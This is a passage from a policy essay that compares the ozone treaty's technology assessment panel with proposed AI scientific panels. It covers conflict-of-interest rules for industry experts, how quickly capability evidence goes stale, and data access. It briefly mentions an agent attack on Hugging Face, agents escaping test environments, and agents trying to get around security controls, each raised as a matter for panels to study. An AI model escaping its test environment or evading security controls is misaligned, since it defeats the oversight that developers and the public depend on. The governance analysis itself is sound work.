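| Shared in confidence | Estimates of progress in algorithms | METR, which may not describe them |
| Not shared | How Anthropic divides computing power between making models more capable and making them safer | Anthropic only |

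METR had planned to check that division of computing power. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic may have had an ordinary reason, such as the time the check would have taken. But the figure would have shown how much computing power the company devotes to safety in practice. Its published policies cannot show this, and a panel has no independent way to estimate it. CFC producers also kept their output secret, but scientists could eventually compare the producers' totals with measurements of the air.

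The public can learn about private evidence through outside assessors. The doubtful wording in the private version of the August report became public because METR had read it and Anthropic allowed METR to quote it. The public knows about the missing figures on computing power only because METR disclosed that the company had cancelled the check. AI companies presumably hold equally important records that no outsider has thought to request.

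## Which lessons carry over to AI and which do not

The panels differ most in how far they let industry in and how they get data that companies hold.

| Panel | Members | Conflicts of interest | Data | Time to an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEAP | About 20, plus committees of about 20 each; many work in the industries concerned | Public declarations; co-chairs and colleagues decide on recusal | Members' own knowledge, published work, figures from governments and companies | Usually within a year |
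| IPBES | Mostly scientists whom governments nominate | Confidential forms; a separate committee decides | Published research; almost no confidential data | Two to four years |
| UN AI panel | 40 experts, eight with posts at companies | Members disclose, but the panel publishes neither declarations nor recusal rules | Published research and company disclosures | A year; briefs within weeks |
| EU scientific panel | Up to 60 experts, none employed by an AI provider | Public declarations; the secretariat helps to manage conflicts | Company records that the Commission can demand | No fixed cycle; alerts when needed |
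| International AI Safety Report | About 100 experts, mostly from outside the AI companies | Company staff review drafts but cannot require changes | Published research and test results | A year; shorter updates in between |

The EU panel is the only one with a legal route to AI companies' records, but it excludes the people who would understand those records best. TEAP, by contrast, includes many industry engineers, publishes their interests and usually answers questions within a year. An AI panel could easily copy TEAP's rules, but it would be much harder to reproduce the circumstances that made TEAP's advice reliable.

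### How quickly evidence goes out of date

METR's latest estimate is that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. If a measured capability keeps growing at that rate, then over t months it grows by a factor of

growth = 2^(t/3.6)

The table compares this with a doubling time of seven months, the slow end of the range in the UN panel's July report.

| Delay | Example | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
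|---|---|---|---|
| 26 days | UN brief on the Hugging Face attack | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 2 months | A short update | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| 1 year | A TEAP task force | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 3 years | One term on the UN AI panel | 1,000 times | 35 times |
| 3 years 7 months | The IPBES business assessment | 4,000 times | 70 times |

Which of the two doubling times is right hardly matters over two months, but over three years their results differ by a factor of almost 30. Readers of a slow assessment would therefore know that its figures were out of date, but not by how much.

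Evidence also keeps going out of date after publication. The figures in the UN panel's first report end in May 2026. By the next report, a year later, a capability that doubles every 3.6 months will have grown tenfold. Writing the report a few weeks faster would barely narrow this gap. Updating a few key figures every two months would help much more, and the panel could do so without revising the rest of the report.

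None of this arithmetic measures risk. A system that can handle software tasks ten times as long is not ten times as dangerous. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, describe a risk model as something that connects a hazard to the likelihood of an accident or attack and to the size of the harm. Suppose that an attack on a water company takes three steps. The chance that it succeeds is

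P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃

where each p is the chance of completing a step once the earlier ones have worked. If AI raises p₁ from 0.1 to 1, the attack becomes ten times as likely to succeed. If p₁ was already 0.9, the same AI raises the overall chance by only 11 per cent. The expected harm also depends on how many people try, how much damage they can do and whether the water company uses AI to defend itself.

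American nuclear regulators published a study in 1975 that estimated the risk of reactor accidents by multiplying the chances of the individual failures that could lead to one. Jackson and colleagues warn that this method assumes engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail. Engineers cannot yet do this for general-purpose AI systems.

Capability tests are better at ruling out a danger than at proving one. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that can answer biology exam questions may still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon.

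Reassuring findings about what AI cannot do go out of date first. If a model can do a task today, a later one probably can too, but a finding that no model can do a task may be wrong within months. A panel could print a review date beside each finding of this second kind. Findings about past events, such as how many agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, don't need a review date.

### An employee with shares

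TEAP's 2012 conflict-of-interest rules are detailed enough to apply to a hypothetical AI case. Suppose a panel with the same rules sets up a task force to assess whether a frontier developer's new model could help criminals break into power stations. The panel wants to appoint Mara, an engineer who ran the company's own tests of this ability. She owns shares in the company and will receive more next year under her contract.

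Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel*, Mara would have to disclose:

- her job, and who pays for her time on the task force
- her shares, and any patents she holds on the technology under review
- any paid research on the subject, and any significant advice to a government about the rules that the panel serves
- the relevant jobs, shares and patents of her partner and dependants

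The shares Mara is due to receive next year are a less clear case. The rules exclude interests that might arise in the future, but she already has a contractual right to these shares, so a careful panel would want her to list them on the form.

Mara could withhold commercial secrets, such as her role in developing an unreleased model, but would then have to stay out of all work on related topics. A member of the methyl bromide committee who kept a fumigant secret would have to stay out of work on a few treatments. But a general-purpose model could be related to almost everything on an AI panel's agenda, so keeping one secret might leave Mara with nothing to work on.

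The permission to withhold information covers Mara's interests, not the evidence about the model. The rules don't require her to bring the test results, and her employer would probably forbid it. The panel could work hard to manage her conflict of interest and still learn only what the company was willing to share.

Even if Mara disclosed everything, a reasonable person would doubt that she could be objective. A bad finding about her employer's model could delay its release and reduce the value of her shares. The panel should keep her out of both the discussion and the decision on that model. It might have to exclude her from the assessments of all other leading models too, because a bad finding about a competitor's model could help her company, and the rules also count an unfair advantage for any organisation as a conflict.

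The panel would then lose the person who knows most about the tests. Suppose the company's results show the model failing at the last step of an attack. Mara may know that a broken software tool caused the failure and that the model succeeded once her team fixed the tool. TEAP's rules allow a recused member to answer questions, but only if the panel asks, and perhaps nobody else would know enough to ask about the tool. If the panel had excluded her for withholding information, it is unclear whether she could answer questions at all, because the rule allowing answers covers members with a conflict of interest.

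It would be better to hear from her before the discussion starts. She could explain in writing how the tests worked and what might make the results misleading, answer questions on the record, and leave before the members decide what to conclude. She would not have to join the task force, because TEAP's rules let anyone present information with prior notice.

The Convention on Biological Diversity has a more permissive rule. Its organisers can appoint an expert with a potential conflict of interest, on certain conditions, if they have little chance of finding the full range of expertise otherwise. An AI panel might need this exception because few people outside the largest companies have trained a frontier model, but it could end up using it almost every time, and the rule would soon have no effect. Under this exception, it would be safer to let people like Mara explain evidence but not draw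 conclusions from it.

The panel could also look for someone who has left the company and sold their shares, since TEAP's rules cover only current interests. But a former employee's knowledge goes out of date much faster in AI than it did in fire protection, where a retired engineer's decades of work on halons remained useful. A one-year waiting period would make a former AI engineer more independent, but the companies might have changed their methods several times by then.

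Readers should be able to see Mara's interests, whatever the panel decided about her. Tucker and colleagues note that the European Medicines Agency publishes individual experts' disclosure forms in a searchable database. An AI panel could do the same and add a short note on each recusal. TEAP does not publish its recusals.

### Whether ozone is a model at all

Some scholars doubt that other fields can learn much from the ozone treaty. They were writing about climate change, but most of their reasons also apply to AI.

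*Ozone and climate governance* (Grundmann, 2018) argues that ozone loss was a "tame" problem, one with an identifiable solution and a clear way to tell when it has been solved. Governments could ban the chemicals and wait for chlorine in the atmosphere to fall to its earlier level. Five companies in four countries dominated CFC production, and cheap substitutes were becoming available. People can only manage a "wicked" problem, such as crime or climate change, and they disagree about what would count as success. Grundmann concludes that "we should abandon loose talk about 'learning from Montreal'".

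Grundmann also doubts that scientists brought about the treaty by presenting a united view. An important report on the long-term loss of ozone came out in 1988, a year after governments signed. American producers had already lost most of their aerosol business to a national ban and wanted their European competitors to face the same restrictions. If he is right, governments may fail to agree on AI even after a panel gets every expert to agree.

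AI is closer to his wicked problems. Most governments want more AI, and they disagree about which of its harms matter. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* mentions a database that lists 1,600 AI risks. No measurement could show that all of them had returned to normal.

But parts of the ozone problem were wicked too. Governments never settled what "economically feasible" meant for methyl bromide, so they fought over the committee's advice. An AI panel should expect more disputes like this than successes like electronics solvents. Grundmann also suggests dividing a wicked problem into smaller ones, each with its own measure of success. TEAP's committees did much the same when they split solvents and refrigeration into separate uses, so his argument is more useful as a guide to applying the ozone case than as a reason to ignore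 it.

Technology policy researcher Frank Laird raised a different doubt in *Just Say No to Greenhouse Gas Emissions Targets*, written around the end of 2000 for Issues in Science and Technology. He argued that the Montreal Protocol was a model only for problems that shared its crucial features. The protocol limits the production and use of a few chemicals, which companies make on purpose in a modest number of factories. Carbon dioxide comes from hundreds of millions of separate fires and engines, so governments would argue endlessly about how to count it.

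Training a frontier model is more like making CFCs, because few companies can afford it, it is always deliberate, and it takes large data centres. Using AI is more like burning fuel, because huge numbers of people do it for different purposes and no government could count all the effects. Laird's argument suggests that a panel will find it easier to track the development of AI than the harm it does. But even development could be hard to track, since unreported production of CFC-11 went undetected for years although it could have happened on a large scale in only a few places.

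### What AI has and what it lacks

TEAP served a treaty with a timetable for phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals, and AI has no equivalent. Scholefield and colleagues describe the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI as the first legally binding treaty on the subject, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law and has no timetable for phasing anything out. The EU's AI Act comes closer because it requires companies to reduce the risks of their largest models. Companies with such a legal duty benefit from learning how others meet it cheaply, which is much the same reason CFC users lent good engineers to TEAP.

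Governments could ask narrow questions about AI as soon as they decided to. Within a few months, a committee could find out how quickly developers can shut down an agent that has escaped from a test and what it would cost to do it faster, though it could not say in that time whether AI is dangerous. For the narrow questions, committee members would at least know what evidence they needed.

Relying on customers to check developers' claims is a bigger problem. The many competing businesses that use AI could correct a developer who exaggerated the burden of a safeguard. If a developer claimed that banks would never accept a delay before an agent moved money, a bank's engineer could point out that banks already accept such delays. But the companies that used CFCs had to replace them, whereas most companies that use AI want to use more of it, so they have little reason to challenge a developer's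 claim that its model is safe for everyone else.

Rival developers could fill part of this gap. If one company says that nobody can record everything an agent does, a competitor that already does so can prove it wrong. But developers share an interest in whether frontier models are judged too dangerous to build, just as equipment makers and chemical companies shared an interest when they overlooked hydrocarbon refrigerators.

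The University of Amsterdam quotes Ans Kolk, who studies business and environmental policy, as saying that negotiators often forget to invite smaller companies that would benefit from new rules. In AI, these might be firms that sell monitoring software or test models for security flaws. They would be keen to expose a developer's weak safeguards but might also exaggerate the need for their own products, so the panel would need to hear from both these firms and the developers.

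No outside measurement of AI is as good as the air samples that revealed illegal CFC-11. The best candidate is the computing power that companies use for training. Ho and colleagues suggest that monitoring data centres could reveal large training runs, and Scholefield and colleagues describe computing power as an "initial filter" for models that may need a closer look. But computing power is a poor measure of what a model can do, and it gets worse with time. According to estimates that Ho and colleagues cited in 2023, the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 calculations to train today would take 10^24 in two years, and a threshold fixed at 10^25 would miss it.

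A panel could also ask developers for confidential figures and publish only the totals, as the CFC producers' accountants did. But that survey covered twenty companies. With only three frontier developers, each could work out the combined figure for the other two, and with only two, each could work out the other's figure. The method would work better for something many companies record, such as attempts by AI agents to get around security controls, than for the computing power used for the most advanced models.

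National governments could collect the data instead. The Global Observatory describes systems in which countries assess their own risks and report to a UN body, which combines the results. This is cheap and uses local knowledge, but some countries report late or carelessly. It would also repeat a weakness of the ozone system, where governments' reported totals for CFC-11 seemed accurate until measurements of the air contradicted them. An AI panel would at least need permission for outside testers to check a sample of the reports.

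### Designs with governments or scientists in charge

Many early proposals for an AI panel took the climate panel as their model. The best known, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023), called for a new body to assess and validate the scientific evidence on AI safety. Its signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran another AI company.

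Ho and colleagues proposed a similar "Commission on Frontier AI" that year, modeled on the climate panel, IPBES and the ozone treaty's Scientific Assessment Panel. TEAP's experience is more relevant to such a commission than the Scientific Assessment Panel's, because the commission would depend on companies for much of its evidence, whereas atmospheric scientists could collect their own samples without relying on DuPont.

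Ho and colleagues acknowledged the main weakness of their idea, which is that governments could more easily find experts who agree with them in AI than in climate science. Climate science was an established discipline when governments began to nominate experts, and its standards gave those experts some protection from politics. Research on advanced AI is younger and more divided. Ho and colleagues thought that looser, less official panels might be better able to keep up with the field.

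Researchers could instead organise the process themselves. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, a major AI research conference, run pilot projects based on the climate panel's methods. This would avoid government vetoes and involve people who follow the research closely. But the paper acknowledges that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. A search for consensus would therefore produce the least on those risks, which is where governments most want help. Giving governments competing estimates, with the reasons for each, would be more useful there than a statement all the experts could accept.

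The Carnegie Endowment (2024) recommended two assessments, because one report can't easily be both fast and politically authoritative. The UN would produce broad reports every few years with heavy government involvement, and an independent body would report every year on the risks of advanced AI. The Carnegie Endowment also warned against a purely scientist-led process at the UN, which might be less informative about the risks of AI and still lack the political support that comes from involving every government.

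The UN then set up a panel much like the one described in that warning. Governments cannot edit its reports, but they can ignore them more easily. The *International AI Safety Report* does roughly what the Carnegie Endowment wanted the independent body to do. The UN panel draws on that report, and Yoshua Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, so agreement between them should not count as two independent opinions.

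The most detailed design for the UN panel came from Oxford, before governments agreed on the current design. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, tried to use companies' knowledge without giving companies a say in the final report. A committee of 15 to 20 experts would write the annual report. Current employees of companies or governments could not join, nor could anyone earning significant consulting fees from them, but former employees could. Four working groups of 15 to 20 people each would supply the material, and each group could include up to three people with ties to industry or campaign groups.

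Three people out of 15 to 20 is about the same share as on the UN panel, where eight of the 40 members have company posts. On the UN panel, company employees sign off on the whole report together with everyone else. Under the Oxford proposal, company employees would help write a working group's findings, but people without company ties would decide what went into the annual report. Developers and smaller companies would also meet the committee at least three times a year to comment on its draft. Mara could be useful in a working group if it had proper recusal rules.

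The working groups would report every six months, with extra reports on urgent subjects, and could publish drafts before the committee had finished with them. This schedule would be a clear improvement on a yearly report, but some figures would still be badly out of date, because a capability that doubles every 3.6 months grows about threefold in six months.

The weakest part of the proposal is the role it gives governments. A council of 40 governments would approve the annual report and could change its wording by a two-thirds majority, even if the experts objected. For instance, 27 governments could weaken a finding about surveillance. The proposal has no equivalent of IPBES's check of a summary against the full report. It does handle vetoes better than IPBES, because a government that lost the vote could add a dissenting footnote but could not hold up the text. This arrangement would be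 a good compromise if the experts could reject any change that the evidence contradicted.

### A panel that answers set questions

The ozone case suggests a more modest body, with several small committees that answer specific questions from governments. Governments could not edit the answers. One committee might cover the security of AI agents, another testing, and a third incident reporting. Like TEAP's committees, each would have about 20 members with different commercial interests.

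If governments asked how quickly developers could cut off an agent that had left its test environment, engineers from several developers would describe their current systems, and people from cloud companies, banks and security firms would challenge anything that sounded wrong. Independent testers would try some of the methods on models they could run themselves. The committee could publish a dated first answer after two months, invite criticism, and correct the answer two months later. It would state how much of the evidence came from developers and which claims the testers had confirmed.

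The same engineers should not decide how dangerous escaped agents are. They could supply evidence, but people without a stake in the companies would have to weigh it, as with pesticides in the pollinator assessment.

Keeping the committees separate from any regulator would also help. United Nations University (2025) argues that a scientific body is more credible when it does not also regulate. An engineer whose remarks might get her employer fined would choose her words carefully or bring a lawyer. The European Commission could send questions to such a committee and use its answers, but use its own powers and scientific panel to investigate particular companies.

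The best objection to this design is that nobody has to take part. The ozone treaty made users of CFCs give them up, but most governments have not made AI developers give up anything. A company could therefore join a committee mainly to watch its competitors or to argue that every safeguard was too expensive. Trade secrets would make this worse, because an engineer could always say that the evidence was confidential.

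Set questions also leave gaps. A government with a successful AI industry might prefer not to ask about the dangers of AI-driven research, and others might not know enough to ask. Broad reports like the UN panel's would still be needed to find questions that nobody had thought of or wanted to raise.

These objections rule out a TEAP for the whole of AI, but they are weaker where companies already have legal duties. The EU requires developers of the largest models to report serious incidents, and California and New York also have reporting laws. A single form for all these laws would save developers money. A first committee could work out what the form should contain, how soon a company can reliably fill it in, and which details the company can share with competitors without helping attackers.
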